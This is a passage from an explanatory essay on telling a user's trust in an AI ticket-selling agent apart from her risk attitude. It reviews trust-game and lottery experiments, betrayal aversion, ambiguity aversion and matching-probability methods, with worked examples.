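A more serious problem is that these experiments don't separate risk attitude from belief. The unstable tower has the better average only if its chance of standing is above 20/105, or about 0.19, and the true chance was 0.20. The online participants had to judge that chance from five videos, one of which showed a success. Anyone whose estimate was slightly too low would choose the stable tower without being risk-averse. Kwon and colleagues write that drivers "overestimated" the chance of a red light, but they fitted the model to choices alone, and a fitted weight could represent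 a belief, an attitude or some of each. The distinction would matter for an agent trying to find out why its user had refused a plan, though it doesn't for a robot that only has to avoid someone's hand.

The main tests covered single decisions in which the robot already knew the payoffs and the odds. Four years later, Clatterbuck and colleagues considered how to match AI agents to their users' risk attitudes, so that an agent would make a user's choices for her as well as predict them. They compared imitating a user's past behaviour, instructing the agent directly, and training it on her stated or observed preferences. They concluded that some methods of collecting the necessary data are much more reliable than others.

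### How stable a risk attitude is

An agent that has estimated someone's risk attitude in one task can reuse the estimate only if the attitude lasts and different tasks measure the same thing. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested both conditions in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each person completed 39 measures of three kinds: questionnaires about willingness to take risks, reports of risky habits such as smoking, and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. After six months, 109 of them repeated all the measures.

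The researchers extracted a general factor from the answers, a single score for what the measures have in common. Scores taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.85, which is high for a psychological trait. But the factor came from the questionnaires and the reports of habits, and it accounted for little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. On average, those tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 with the questionnaires and 0.08 with one another.

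*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures from 57 samples with 579,114 respondents and found much the same. The psychologist Rui Mata worked on both studies. The table's retest correlations come from Frey and colleagues, and its other two columns come from Bagaïni and colleagues. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

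| Kind of measure | Retest after six months | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Lotteries and similar tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation between different kinds of measure was about 0.1 or less. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who is more cautious than most on one kind of measure has about a 53 percent chance of being so on another, compared with 50 percent if the measures were unrelated. How well two measures agreed depended much more on whether they were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, than on their reliability. Reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in agreement, which suggests that noise is not the main reason for the low correlations.

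Even when the stakes are similar, different lottery tasks often give inconsistent estimates of the same person's risk aversion. Holzmeister and Stefan had 198 students complete four standard tasks. A student's choices in each task implied a range for their coefficient of risk aversion. The ranges from two tasks were compatible in fewer than half of the comparisons, roughly the same rate as in simulations of people choosing at random.

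What people say about their general willingness to take risks can therefore fairly be called stable, at least over months, but a number like Ben's a, which comes from choices between gambles, cannot. If a task has a reliability of 0.25, an agent's best guess about someone's lasting attitude should move only a quarter of the way from the population average towards that person's score on the task. To predict a different kind of risky behaviour, the agent should move its guess about a tenth of the way. A user who seems very cautious about a concert ticket is then only slightly more likely than others to want a cautious travel plan.

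An agent can rely more on an estimate of a person's risk aversion when it reuses the estimate for the same kind of decision in the same area of life. This is especially true if the estimate is based on several choices, since measures with many items were considerably more reliable. Even then, the stakes should be similar, because Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious as the prizes grew.

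### Perceived risk

People's attitude to risk may seem to change partly because their view of what is at stake changes. Frey and colleagues suggest that people may perceive different risks and benefits in different areas of life. Someone who is bold with shares and timid about surgery can have the same attitude to risk in both cases if she thinks that a failed operation would harm her far more than a bad investment.

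Suppose another user, Mia, accepts the agent's 0.9 probability of a sale and is risk-neutral. She also thinks that if her ticket doesn't sell, the resale site will close her account, which is worth 350 dollars to her. She calculates that the agent's plan averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 350 = 55 dollars, so she takes the dealer's 60. She expects a larger loss from failure than Ben does, but she isn't risk-averse. An observer who knew her belief about the sale but not her worry about the account would have to attribute her choice to risk aversion, with an a of about 0.21 or less, and would carry that mistake into every later task. If the site doesn't close accounts over unsold tickets, telling her so is enough to change her answer.

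The drivers in Kwon and colleagues' experiment may have been in Mia's position. The instructions put the cost of running the light at 500 dollars, but a participant who pictured a collision would have had good reason to stop even at a 5 percent risk.

Differences in perception probably can't explain all of the disagreement between tasks. After each task, Holzmeister and Stefan asked the students how risky they thought their decision was, and the answers were significantly related to the risk aversion their choices implied. Students whose choices looked bold in one task and cautious in another seem to have known they were taking more risk in the first.

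## Telling trust and risk aversion apart from choices

Choices between the agent's plan and a sure sum cannot show whether Ben doubts the agent or dislikes gambles, even if the agent works for him for months and sees many such choices. In technical terms, these choices do not identify his belief and his risk attitude separately. A quantity in a model is identified if the available observations could, in principle, fix its value.

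### Repeated choices about one plan

Let the risky plan pay x dollars if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails, and let the safe plan pay s dollars. With power utility, the acceptance threshold is then (s/x)^a, as it was (60/100)^a for the concert ticket. A person accepts when p is above it, and raising both sides to the power 1/a gives

s / x < p^(1/a)

She accepts the agent's plan as long as the safe payoff is below a certain fraction of the risky one. If that fraction is 0.49, she prefers the plan to any sure sum under 49 dollars when the prize is 100, and to any under 490 when the prize is 1,000. Further choices can measure the fraction more precisely, but many pairs of belief and a produce the same fraction. She could be risk-neutral and believe she has a 0.49 chance of getting the prize, or she could have an a of 0.5 and believe the chance is 0.7, because 0.7² = 0.49.

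A harder task doesn't help either. Suppose the plan pays only if the agent sells two tickets, and she thinks the sales are independent. Her belief is then p² and her fraction is p^(2/a), the square of the old fraction.

To tell trust and risk aversion apart, the observer has to ask about something other than the agent's plan. The table compares three people who value the plan equally and therefore make the same choices about it. Amounts are in dollars.

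| Question | a = 1, belief 0.49 | a = 0.5, belief 0.70 | a = 0.1, belief 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum as good as the agent's plan | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Sure sum as good as a 50 percent chance of 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Known chance of 100 as good as the agent's plan | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Sure sum as good as the plan if failure pays 50 | 74.50 | 83.20 | 95.50 |
| Sure sum as good as 100 if the agent fails | 51 | 9 | almost 0 |

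Any row after the first is enough to tell them apart, but each relies on different assumptions.

### Adding a gamble with known odds

The gamble in the second row does not involve the agent. For the person in the middle column, the calculation goes as follows.

1. She finds a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars as good as 25 dollars for sure. So 0.5 × 100^a = 25^a, which gives 0.5 = 0.25^a and a = 0.5.
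2. She finds the agent's plan as good as 49 dollars for sure. So p × 100^0.5 = 49^0.5, or 10p = 7, and p = 0.7.

An observer who skipped the first step and assumed she was risk-neutral would estimate her belief at 0.49 and think she trusted the agent much less than she does.

The method assumes that she accepts the stated odds, that the same utility curve applies to both gambles, and that the curve has the power form. Small errors in her first answer change the estimate of her belief only slightly. If she says 30 dollars instead of 25, the estimate falls to 0.66, and if she says 20, it rises to 0.74.

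Probability weighting can cause a larger error. The person from the previous section with γ = 0.75 believes the agent has a 0.9 chance of success but values its plan at 81 dollars. She values the 50 percent gamble at 47 dollars, so she seems almost risk-neutral, and the method estimates her belief at about 0.825. It underestimates her trust because she distorts a chance of 0.9 more than a chance of 0.5.

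### Matching probability

A gamble whose odds are close to the agent's would avoid that error, and the observer can find one by varying the odds instead of the sure sum. The person chooses between 100 dollars if the agent makes the sale and 100 dollars if she draws a winning ball from a bag of 100. The observer changes the number of winning balls until she finds the two equally good. The chance of drawing a winning ball is then her matching probability, m. For any utility function u,

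p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(0) = m × u(100) + (1 − m) × u(0)

Moving everything to one side gives

(p − m) × (u(100) − u(0)) = 0

She prefers 100 dollars to nothing, so the second factor is not zero. This means m must equal p, and utility cancels out. Ana switches at 50 winning balls and Ben at 90, and Ben's extreme dislike of risk does not affect where he switches. Probability weighting also cancels out if she weights both chances in the same way, since w(p) = w(m) only when p = m.

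The derivation assumes that she treats her belief about the agent like a known chance of the same size. Someone with ambiguity aversion prefers known odds to unknown ones, so she would choose the bag even if it held somewhat fewer than 100p winning balls, and her matching probability would be lower than her belief.

She must also have no other stake in the agent's success. Suppose the agent is already trying to sell her ticket and offers her the choice as a side bet. If it succeeds, she will have 100 dollars from the sale, so another 100 adds less utility than it would after a failure. The person with a = 0.5 and a belief of 0.7 would then give a matching probability of only 0.49. Choosing the bag must therefore mean giving up the agent's plan.

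### Changing what failure pays

The last two rows of the table need no bag. If the venue buys back unsold tickets for 50 dollars, the risk-neutral person raises her value for the plan from 49 to 74.50, while the person with a = 0.5 raises hers to 83.20. A bet on failure, such as insurance that pays out when the agent fails, separates them further. The observer looks for the value of a at which the implied probabilities of success and failure add up to one. For the person in the middle column, 0.49^a + 0.09^a = 1, which again gives a = 0.5.

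These calculations still need the power formula. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published the tradeoff method in 1996, which measures utility without that formula when the probabilities are unknown. It can start from the sure sum of 49 dollars.

1. She finds 100 dollars on success and nothing on failure as good as 49 dollars in both cases. Rearranging the two expected utilities gives p × [u(100) − u(49)] = (1 − p) × [u(49) − u(0)].
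2. The observer asks what payoff on success, with nothing on failure, would be as good as 100 dollars on success and 49 on failure. She answers 169, so p × [u(169) − u(100)] = (1 − p) × [u(49) − u(0)].
3. The right-hand sides are the same, so u(169) − u(100) = u(100) − u(49).

The belief p has cancelled out. Going from 100 to 169 dollars is worth as much to her as going from 49 to 100. A risk-neutral person would have answered 151 in step 2. Repeating the question from 169 upwards gives more amounts equally spaced in utility, until the observer has enough to draw her utility curve.

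One more sure sum then shows how likely she thinks the plan is to succeed. She finds a sure 125 dollars as good as a plan that pays 169 dollars on success and 49 on failure. On her utility curve, the utility of 125 dollars is 70 percent of the way from that of 49 dollars to that of 169, so she gives the plan a 0.7 chance of success.

Her belief must stay the same while the payoffs change, so the extra 69 dollars should be a bonus and not a higher asking price. She would expect a buyer at 169 dollars to be harder to find. Errors also build up, because each question starts from the previous answer. The last step gives the weight she puts on success, which equals her belief only if she doesn't distort probabilities. For the person with γ = 0.75, it would give 0.81 instead of the correct 0.9, which the matching probability would give.

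### When it matters who caused the outcome

Each of these methods assumes that a sum of money has the same utility whether it comes from the agent, a bag or a dealer. The economist Edi Karni has pointed out that if this is false, a person's choices may not reveal their beliefs. Economists call utility state-dependent when it depends on what happened as well as on what the person receives.

Suppose a user believes the agent has a 0.8 chance of success. She takes little pleasure in money that a machine has made for her, so if the agent succeeds, any sum has only three quarters of its usual utility. If it fails, she is upset and money consoles her, so any sum counts double. Her expected utility for a plan that pays x on success and y on failure is

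0.8 × 0.75 × u(x) + 0.2 × 2 × u(y) = 0.6 × u(x) + 0.4 × u(y)

The right-hand side is also the expected utility of someone who believes the chance is 0.6 and cares only about the money. That person and the user make the same choice between any two such plans. Both have a matching probability of 0.6 for success and 0.4 for failure, which add up to 1, so their answers look consistent. The user's choices can't reveal that she believes the agent's chance is 0.8, though she might say so if asked.

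### The trust game

Economists have mostly studied the overlap between trust and risk in experiments where people both trust and are trusted. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the standard experiment, the trust game or investment game, in 1995. Two anonymous players each receive 10 dollars. The trustor chooses how much of his 10 dollars to send to the trustee, and the experimenter triples that amount. The trustee then decides how much to return. A trustor who expects a purely selfish trustee should send nothing. *Traditional Trust Measurement and the Risk Confound* (Schechter, 2005) reports that only 2 of the 32 trustors in the original experiment sent nothing, and that 24 of the 30 trustees who received money returned some of it.

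Researchers commonly use the amount sent as a measure of trust, but it has the same problem as the ticket seller's refusal. Suppose the trustor has 10 tokens and the trustee will return either half of the tripled amount or nothing. If she sends t tokens, she ends up with 10 + t/2 or 10 − t. A risk-neutral trustor sends everything if she believes the chance of a return is above two thirds, and nothing if she believes it is lower. A risk-averse one with a belief above two thirds sends the amount at which

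p / (2 × (1 − p)) = ((10 + t/2) / (10 − t))^(1 − a)

She sends about 4.5 tokens whether a = 0.5 and her belief is 0.75, or a = 0.1 and her belief is 0.81.

Unlike the ticket sale, the trust game is complicated by generosity. Money sent to the trustee makes him richer, so a trustor may send some without expecting any of it back.

### Lotteries as the measure of risk

If risk attitude affects what trustors do, cautious people should send less. Eckel and Wilson (2004) tested this in *Is trust a risky decision?* by pairing 232 people at two American universities over the internet. Each of the 116 trustors either kept 10 laboratory dollars, worth 5 US dollars, or lent all 10 to a stranger on the other campus. The experimenters doubled each loan, and the stranger decided how to divide the 20 laboratory dollars.

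Each subject also completed three measures of risk attitude. The first was a 40-question survey about seeking thrills and new experiences, and the second was Holt and Laury's list of ten lottery choices. The third was a choice between 10 laboratory dollars for certain and a card gamble that paid 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, with an average of 10. Its payoffs imitated those of earlier trust games.

None of the measures correlated significantly with lending (0.07 for the survey, 0.06 for the lottery list and 0.02 for the card gamble). The amount trustors expected to get back predicted lending far better. In a model with the other variables held at typical values, the predicted chance of lending rose from 0.23 to 0.99 as expectations rose from one standard deviation below average to one above. When the model included expectations, the survey score also became a significant predictor, but the lottery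 list and the card gamble did not.

This result is weaker evidence against a role for risk attitude than it may appear. Only 21 trustors declined to lend. With 116 people, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.24. The measures of risk attitude also conflicted. About three quarters of the subjects took the card gamble, which a risk-averse person should refuse, yet the same group was risk-averse on average according to the lottery list.

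Eckel and Wilson asked trustors about their expectations after the decision and did not pay them for accuracy, so trustors may have reported beliefs that justified their choice. Chetty (2017) also notes in a University of Cape Town master's thesis, *An Experimental Analysis of the Risk-Trust Confound*, that 38 percent of the trustors doubted that they were playing with a real person, so they may not have been thinking about a trustee at all.

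Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, pointed out that the lottery list had not predicted who took the card gamble, so its failure to predict lending might only mean that it predicted small gambles poorly. They therefore compared a trust game with a risk game that was as similar as possible. In Mannheim, 204 students each played one of four versions, deciding how much of 10 units, worth 5 euros, to invest.

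- In one trust version, a human trustee decided what to return and the investor knew nothing about past returns.
- In the other, the investor also saw the returns from one of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's experiments.
- In one risk version, a computer drew the return from those same past results, which the investor saw, and no other person was involved.
- In the other, the computer made the same draw, but a passive human received whatever it did not return to the investor.

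The researchers used Holt and Laury's list to sort investors into three groups. The percentages below are the share of each group that invested at least 4 of their 10 units, combining the two trust versions and the two risk versions.

| Group | Human trustee | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 61 | 61 |
| Risk-neutral | 71 | 67 |
| Risk-seeking | 70 | 92 |

Risk-seeking people invested significantly more when a computer decided, but not when a human did. People also invested nothing or everything more often with human trustees, while with computers they tended to invest about half. Houser and colleagues concluded that decisions to trust are not closely tied to risk attitudes, though they said these attitudes might still affect trust in a more complicated way. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) went further and wrote that general risk attitudes cannot explain trustors' decisions.

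The table doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. The gap between risk-seeking and risk-averse investors is 32 percentage points with computers and 9 with humans. By a rough calculation, the difference between those gaps is about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually require about 2. The effect with computers also depends on only 26 risk-seeking people. It appeared only after the researchers sorted people into three groups, and not as a simple correlation. They took the groups from Holt and Laury's paper, which left them less room to choose a convenient division, but they counted 121 possible ways to divide people.

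We would also expect a weaker pattern with human trustees even if risk attitude mattered just as much. The investors who faced the computer all saw its true odds, so they differed mainly in risk attitude. Those who faced a human could also differ in what they believed about him. Someone who thinks trustees never return anything will invest nothing, whether she is bold or cautious. Unless the experimenter measures these beliefs, differences in them make the effect of risk attitude harder to detect.

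### Gambles built like the trust game

Schechter did find an effect of risk attitude, using a gamble that closely resembled the trust game. Her subjects were 188 people aged 18 to 84, each from a different household, in fifteen villages in rural Paraguay. They won about two days' wages on average, so the stakes were much higher than in the student experiments. In each game, a player received 8,000 guaranies and could risk 0, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000.

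In the risk game, players bet on the roll of a die and got back anything from nothing on a 1 to two and a half times the bet on a 6, with an average of 125 percent. In the trust game, which came second, Schechter tripled the amount each player sent, and another villager decided how much to return. Players got back about 130 percent of what they sent on average, so the average returns in the two games were similar. The average player bet 3,436 guaranies in the risk game and sent 3,745 in the trust game. Forty percent chose the same amount both times.

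For every extra 1,000 guaranies that players bet on the die, they sent about 280 more in the trust game, after allowing for age, education, wealth and other characteristics. Men sent 578 guaranies more than women, but the gap fell to 362 and was no longer significant once Schechter accounted for the bet on the die. She concluded that men sent more because they were less risk-averse, not because they trusted more.

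She also wrote that risk attitudes largely explain the variation in how much people sent, which overstates the result. Adding the bet to her model raised the share of variation it explained from 22 to 28 percent. Differences in belief, which she did not measure directly, could account for much of the rest.

Generosity did not explain the link. Schechter controlled for how much each player returned as a trustee, gifts to friends and family, and donations to the church and communal projects. None of these changed the effect of the bet much.

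The order of the games is a more serious concern, because players who have just bet on a die may treat the next decision as another bet. Schechter's main check was to test whether the bet predicted how much people returned as trustees, and it did not. But trustees face no uncertainty, so this result doesn't show whether trustors saw their decision as a bet, and she accepted that it was not conclusive. Chetty adds that players knew their winnings from the die before the trust game, and being richer might have changed how much they sent. This is somewhat less of a concern, because a lucky roll had no significant effect on the amount sent.

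In *Trust and risk revisited*, a 2014 working paper published in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in 2016, Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues made the risk measure even more like the trust game by keeping the human trustee and removing the uncertainty about the odds. Their 92 students in Utrecht played an ordinary trust game and a "risky trust game". Half played the ordinary game first, and none received feedback until the end, which avoids both problems with Schechter's design.

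In the risky trust game, the experimenters assigned four trustees to each trustor. Each trustee had privately decided either to keep everything or to return half of the tripled amount. The trustor stated how much she would send if none, one, two, three or all four were going to return money. The experimenters then used the amount she had stated for the actual number and paired her with one of the four at random. She therefore knew the correct odds for each amount she chose, but the outcome still depended on a person's decision.

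| Trustees who return money | Average sent, out of 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 1.02 |
| 1 of 4 | 1.83 |
| 2 of 4 | 3.45 |
| 3 of 4 | 6.28 |
| 4 of 4 | 8.59 |
| Unknown (ordinary trust game) | 3.6 |

Fairley and colleagues used each person's five answers to estimate the exponent of that person's power utility function. The least risk-averse third sent nearly 4 tokens more in the ordinary trust game than the most risk-averse third. The students also completed Holt and Laury's list, but their answers to it did not significantly predict how much they sent and were unrelated to the exponents from the risky trust game.

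These exponents rank people, but they are not values of *a* like Ben's. Someone who sent nothing when two or fewer trustees were trustworthy, and everything when three or more were, behaved exactly as a risk-neutral person should. The method gave such people an exponent of 0.656 instead of the 1 that means risk neutrality, probably because the equation behind the estimates applies to people who send only part of their tokens.

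About 30 percent of the students sent tokens even when no trustee would return any, so something besides risk attitude also affected the answers. Anyone who did so out of generosity would also tend to send more in the ordinary game, which could create a link between the two games even if risk played no role. Fairley and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who sent tokens when sending meant a certain loss or held some back when sending meant a certain gain. The link held among the remaining 51, so generosity or confusion is unlikely to explain all of it.

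### Why the results differ

The table compares the four experiments. All of Schechter's players acted as trustors. The 96 trustors listed for Houser and colleagues are those who faced a human.

| Study | Trustors | Measure of risk attitude | Did it predict trust? | Measure of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckel and Wilson | 116 | Survey, lottery list, card gamble | Only the survey, after allowing for expectations | Expected return, unpaid |
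| Schechter | 188 | Bet on a die with similar payoffs | Yes | None |
| Houser and colleagues | 96 | Lottery list | No | None |
| Fairley and colleagues | 92 | Lottery list | No | Most likely number of trustworthy trustees |
| Fairley and colleagues | 92 | Trust game with known odds | Yes | Same |

The lottery list failed to predict trusting behaviour in all three experiments that used it, but a noisy measure could miss a real link. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of lottery tasks at about 0.25. Even with a perfect measure of trusting behaviour, the observed correlation would be half the true one, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. A true correlation of 0.30 would look like 0.15, which is what Fairley and colleagues found between the lottery list and the amount sent. With 92 people, they could not distinguish it from zero. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of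 that size would require about 350 trustors.

Better analysis of the lottery data may therefore change the answer. In her own experiment with students in Cape Town in 2016, Chetty estimated risk attitudes with statistical models that allow for mistakes and probability weighting, whereas Houser and colleagues had reduced each person's ten choices to one number. She found that risk preferences predicted decisions with both human and computer trustees, and that students weighted probabilities as prospect theory describes, which can look like distrust. She and her colleagues drew a similar conclusion in the title of a later paper, *The trust game does not (only) measure trust* (Chetty, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2021).

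The resemblance between the two tasks helps explain the positive results, but it can also exaggerate them. A player who tends to choose the middle of any range will bet a middling sum on a die and send a middling sum to a trustee, whatever her attitude to risk. In the risky trust game, the exponent also reflects how people feel about losing money to a person, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser had found differs from losing it to chance. Fairley and colleagues consider this an advantage because a trustor faces that kind of risk, but it means that their measure is not one of risk aversion alone. In Eckel and Wilson's card gamble, similar payoffs were not enough to produce a link, although a single yes-or-no choice over 5 US dollars is a crude measure.

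Differences in trustors' beliefs about trustees could explain much of the remaining conflict between findings. In the version of the trust game that Fairley and colleagues used, a risk-neutral or risk-averse trustor who cares only about her own money sends nothing if she believes that fewer than two thirds of trustees will return any. Risk aversion makes a difference only among more optimistic trustors. A group of moderate optimists might therefore show a strong link between risk aversion and trust that would be absent in a group of pessimists with the same risk attitudes.

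Altruism is probably a smaller part of the explanation. In Houser and colleagues' experiment, people invested about the same with the computer whether or not a passive person stood to gain, and Schechter's result barely changed when she controlled for generosity. But students in Utrecht sent some tokens even when doing so meant a sure loss, which suggests that the motive exists. Any experimenter who treats the amount sent as a measure of belief will therefore mistake some altruism for trust.

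The risky trust game also provides most of what an observer needs to measure belief directly. Each student said how much she would send at five known chances and how much she would send when the chance was unknown. The known chance at which she would send the same amount as in the unknown case is a kind of matching probability, and finding it doesn't require assuming a utility function or treating a trustee like a bag of balls. The average student sent 3.6 tokens in the ordinary game and 3.45 when two of the four trustees were trustworthy, so her matching probability was just over one half. She sent only 6.28 tokens when the chance was known to be three quarters, although sending all ten would have brought a higher average return. On this reading, the typical student held back partly because she doubted the trustees and partly because she would not have risked everything even on good odds.

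## Betrayal aversion and ambiguity aversion

Leo also has a ticket to sell, and the dealer offers him 85 dollars. He has seen the agent's record and correctly estimates that it has a 0.9 chance of getting 100 dollars. Like a risk-neutral person, he would choose a draw from the bag with 90 winning balls over the dealer's offer. Yet he turns down the agent's plan and sells to the dealer.

His belief is accurate, so distrust can't explain the refusal. Risk aversion can't explain it either, because he accepts a draw from a bag with the same odds and the same prize. If a choice depended only on payoffs, beliefs and attitude to known odds, he would accept both gambles or neither.

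Betrayal aversion and ambiguity aversion could also produce this pattern. A person with betrayal aversion dislikes a loss more when another party's choice causes it than when chance does. Fairley and colleagues illustrate this with a driver choosing between two roads that have the same chance of a crash caused by a branch. On one road the branch may have fallen from a tree, and on the other someone may have put it there. The driver may well prefer the first road. A person with ambiguity aversion prefers known odds to unknown ones, which can make their matching probability lower than their belief.

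### Minimum acceptable probability

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested whether people demand better odds from a person than from a lottery. In each of three games, a player could take 10 dollars for certain or take a risk that paid 15 dollars if it went well and 8 if it went badly.

- In the decision problem, a lottery determined the result and nobody else was involved.
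- In the risky dictator game, a lottery again determined the result, but a second person received 15 dollars if it went well for the player and 22 if it went badly.
- In the trust game, the second person chose between those two results, and so earned 7 dollars more by letting the player down.

Players stated their minimum acceptable probability (their acceptance threshold), the lowest chance of the good result at which they would take the risk. A risk-neutral player who cares only about her own money should answer (10 − 8) / (15 − 8), or about 0.29.

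The researchers then compared each player's minimum with the actual chance. Players whose minimum was at or below the actual chance took the risk, and the others received 10 dollars, so in theory nobody could gain by exaggerating. In the trust game, the actual chance was the share of second players who chose the fair result, which was 9 out of 31, or 0.29. The two lotteries used the same chance.

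The 145 participants were students in the Boston area. The table counts only those who stated a minimum.

| Game | Players | Mean minimum | Median minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Risky dictator game | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trust game | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The trust game differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Men, women, white students and minority students all set higher minimums in the trust game than in the risky dictator game.

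If being let down feels like losing an extra k dollars, a risk-neutral player's minimum is (2 + k) / (7 + k). An answer of 0.54 implies a k of about 3.90 dollars, nearly twice the 2 dollars the player actually loses by not taking the sure sum.

By the same calculation, the agent's plan is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × k dollars to Leo, so he would refuse it and take the dealer's $85 if k is above 50. If the dealer were offering only $60, k would have to be above 300. Betrayal aversion can therefore easily explain why someone refuses a reliable agent's plan that is slightly better than the safe one, but it is a less likely explanation when the plan is much better.

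### Rival explanations

Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered other reasons for the high minimums. Players may have disliked giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, putting the other person in an awkward position, or owing their earnings to someone's kindness. The minimums alone don't show which motives produced them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favoured betrayal aversion because, in other experiments, people playing employers will pay to punish employees who take a high wage and shirk. This shows that people resent being let down, but not that they avoid trusting others in order to escape that feeling.

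Another problem is that players did not know the actual chance. Fairley and colleagues point out that players may have formed one expectation about the lottery and another about the people in the room. Bohnet and Zeckhauser thought these expectations could not affect the answers, because a minimum is a rule that covers every possible chance.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, explain why a player's expectations could still affect the minimum she gives. If she considers each possible chance separately, she will give the same minimum whatever she expects. But she may instead see her answer as choosing one overall gamble. A higher minimum makes her more likely to end up with the certain 10 dollars and less dependent on a chance she does not know, so she has a reason to raise it if she dislikes unknown odds.

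In their numerical example, a player with no betrayal aversion has a correct minimum of 0.25 in both games. In the trust game, she has a hunch that the actual chance is 0.29, and she thinks it equally likely that the hunch is right and that she knows nothing. In the risky dictator game, she considers every chance equally likely. If she distorts unknown odds about as much as people typically distort known ones, her best minimum is 0.40 in the trust game and 0.31 in the risky dictator game. If she is strongly averse to ambiguity, these minimums rise to 0.73 and 0.39.

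The first pair differs by 0.09, about two fifths of the 0.22 gap that Bohnet and Zeckhauser observed. The second pair differs by 0.34, more than the whole gap. So ambiguity could explain some or all of the result, but we can't tell from the example how much it does explain, because the example relies on assumed beliefs, in particular that players were more pessimistic about people than about a lottery.

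Later experiments also found evidence of betrayal aversion. In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser tried to isolate it by varying how players' uncertainty about the other person was resolved, and reported a substantial effect. *Group identity and betrayal* (2022) found betrayal aversion in a first laboratory experiment that was no weaker towards members of a player's own social group than towards outsiders.

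### When people take more risk with a person

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found the opposite of what betrayal aversion would predict. Students at Cornell University each received 5 dollars. They could keep it or hand it to another student, who would receive 20 dollars and had already decided either to return 10 or to keep everything. The students also decided whether to bet the 5 dollars on an urn that would return 10 dollars or nothing. One group learned that the chance of getting 10 dollars back was 46 percent, whether from the other student or from the urn. The other group learned that it was 80 percent for both.

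| Chance of getting 10 dollars | Students | Trusted the person | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 percent | 35 | 54.3 percent | 28.6 percent |
| 80 percent | 40 | 70.0 percent | 77.5 percent |

At 46 percent, the average return is 4.60 dollars, so even a risk-neutral person should keep her 5 dollars. As expected, most students refused the urn, but most trusted the person. Eleven of the 35 trusted the person but refused the urn, and only two did the reverse, as Leo does. The difference is significant, though it comes from a small group.

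Fetchenhauer and Dunning's explanation is that people dislike being betrayed but dislike showing distrust to a particular person even more. In another of their experiments, over 60 percent of students handed over their money when they already had a partner, but only about 35 percent did so when they would get a partner only if they agreed to play. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players stated in advance what odds they would need from trustees in general, so they could set a high minimum without showing distrust to anyone in particular.

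The two experiments also differed in what the other person received if the first player played safe. At Cornell, a student who kept her 5 dollars left her partner with nothing, whereas Bohnet and Zeckhauser's second player received 10 dollars. Guilt could therefore explain some of the trust at Cornell, but Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite an experiment by Bolton and Ockenfels that suggests otherwise. In it, 46 percent of people gambled when playing safe would leave another person with nothing, and 48 percent gambled when playing safe would leave both people with the same amount.

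Both findings may be correct, because the form of the question affects the answer. People may demand more than the odds justify when asked for their conditions in advance, but accept less when they must say yes or no to a particular partner.

### Ellsberg's urns

In the Cornell experiment everyone knew the odds, but people who deal with an AI agent usually have to estimate them. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why this matters, using a choice between two urns. The first holds equal numbers of red and green balls, and the second holds red and green balls in unknown proportions. A person wins a prize if she draws a ball of the winning colour. Most people choose the first urn whether the winning colour is red or green.

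No set of beliefs about the second urn can justify both choices. Someone who thinks red has a chance below one half must think green has a chance above one half, so she should prefer the second urn when green wins. If she still prefers the known urn, she must have some other reason.

Matching probabilities can reveal the same preference about the agent. Suppose Leo values a prize he wins if the agent succeeds as much as a known 0.84 chance of that prize, and one he wins if it fails as much as a known 0.04 chance. These matching probabilities add up to only 0.88. If he were indifferent to ambiguity, they would be 0.90 and 0.10.

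Betrayal aversion can produce the same two numbers. If the agent's failure feels like losing an extra 60 dollars, and Leo can avoid that feeling by choosing the bag, the prize on success is worth 90 − 6 = 84 dollars to him and the prize on failure 10 − 6 = 4 dollars. The observer can separate the two causes by asking Leo to bet on whether the agent will sell a stranger's ticket. A failure would then not betray Leo, so his answers should return to 0.90 and 0.10 if betrayal aversion was the cause, but stay at 0.84 and 0.04 if ambiguity aversion was.

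### Separating beliefs from ambiguity attitudes

A person can also treat unknown odds differently without disliking them. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, call this a-insensitivity, a failure to distinguish enough between more and less likely events. It pulls matching probabilities towards one half. If Leo were insensitive in this way, he might answer 0.84 for success and 0.16 for failure. These add up to 1, so he would look like someone who believed the chance of success was 0.84.

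The observer can detect the problem with three possible outcomes, but not with two. Suppose the agent might sell the ticket in the morning, sell it in the afternoon or not sell it, and Leo believes the chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The observer measures six matching probabilities, one for each outcome and one for each pair of outcomes.

| Outcome | Matching probability | Pair that covers the other two outcomes | Matching probability |
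|---|---|---|---|
| Morning sale | 0.585 | Afternoon sale or no sale | 0.415 |
| Afternoon sale | 0.33 | Morning sale or no sale | 0.67 |
| No sale | 0.16 | Any sale | 0.84 |
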